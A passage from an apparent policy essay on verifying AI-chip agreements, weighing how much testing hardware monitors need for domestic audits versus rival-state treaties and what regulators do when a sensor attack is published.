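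| Treaty between rivals, chips running | An attacked pilot with testers who have a state's resources, then a gradual increase in scale | Letting the chips stay on | AI Frontiers would rely on inspectors inside the companies instead |

Every entry in the second and third columns is a judgement. No experiment has shown, for example, that an integrated pilot is enough for a domestic audit. The last column lists existing proposals, which also rest mainly on argument.

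The domestic row is the easiest to dispute, because the amount of testing needed depends on what else the regulator can rely on. A regulator with severe penalties and well-protected whistleblowers could reasonably start with less testing, especially if the alternative were no check at all. A regulator that had to rely on the equipment alone should require more.

Partly tested verification is harder to justify for a treaty that lets AI chips keep running than for domestic regulation. If a company deceives its own regulator, the government can still investigate, change the law or close the site. But a state that slows its AI development because it trusts a faulty monitor may not discover the fault until its rival's new model appears, and by then it can't recover the lost time.

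Systems can also lose their place in the table. If someone publishes a new way to fool a power sensor, an audit that depends on the sensor should go back to closer inspections until testers have tried the attack on the repaired version. Regulators can plan for this by keeping enough inspectors on staff to manage without it.
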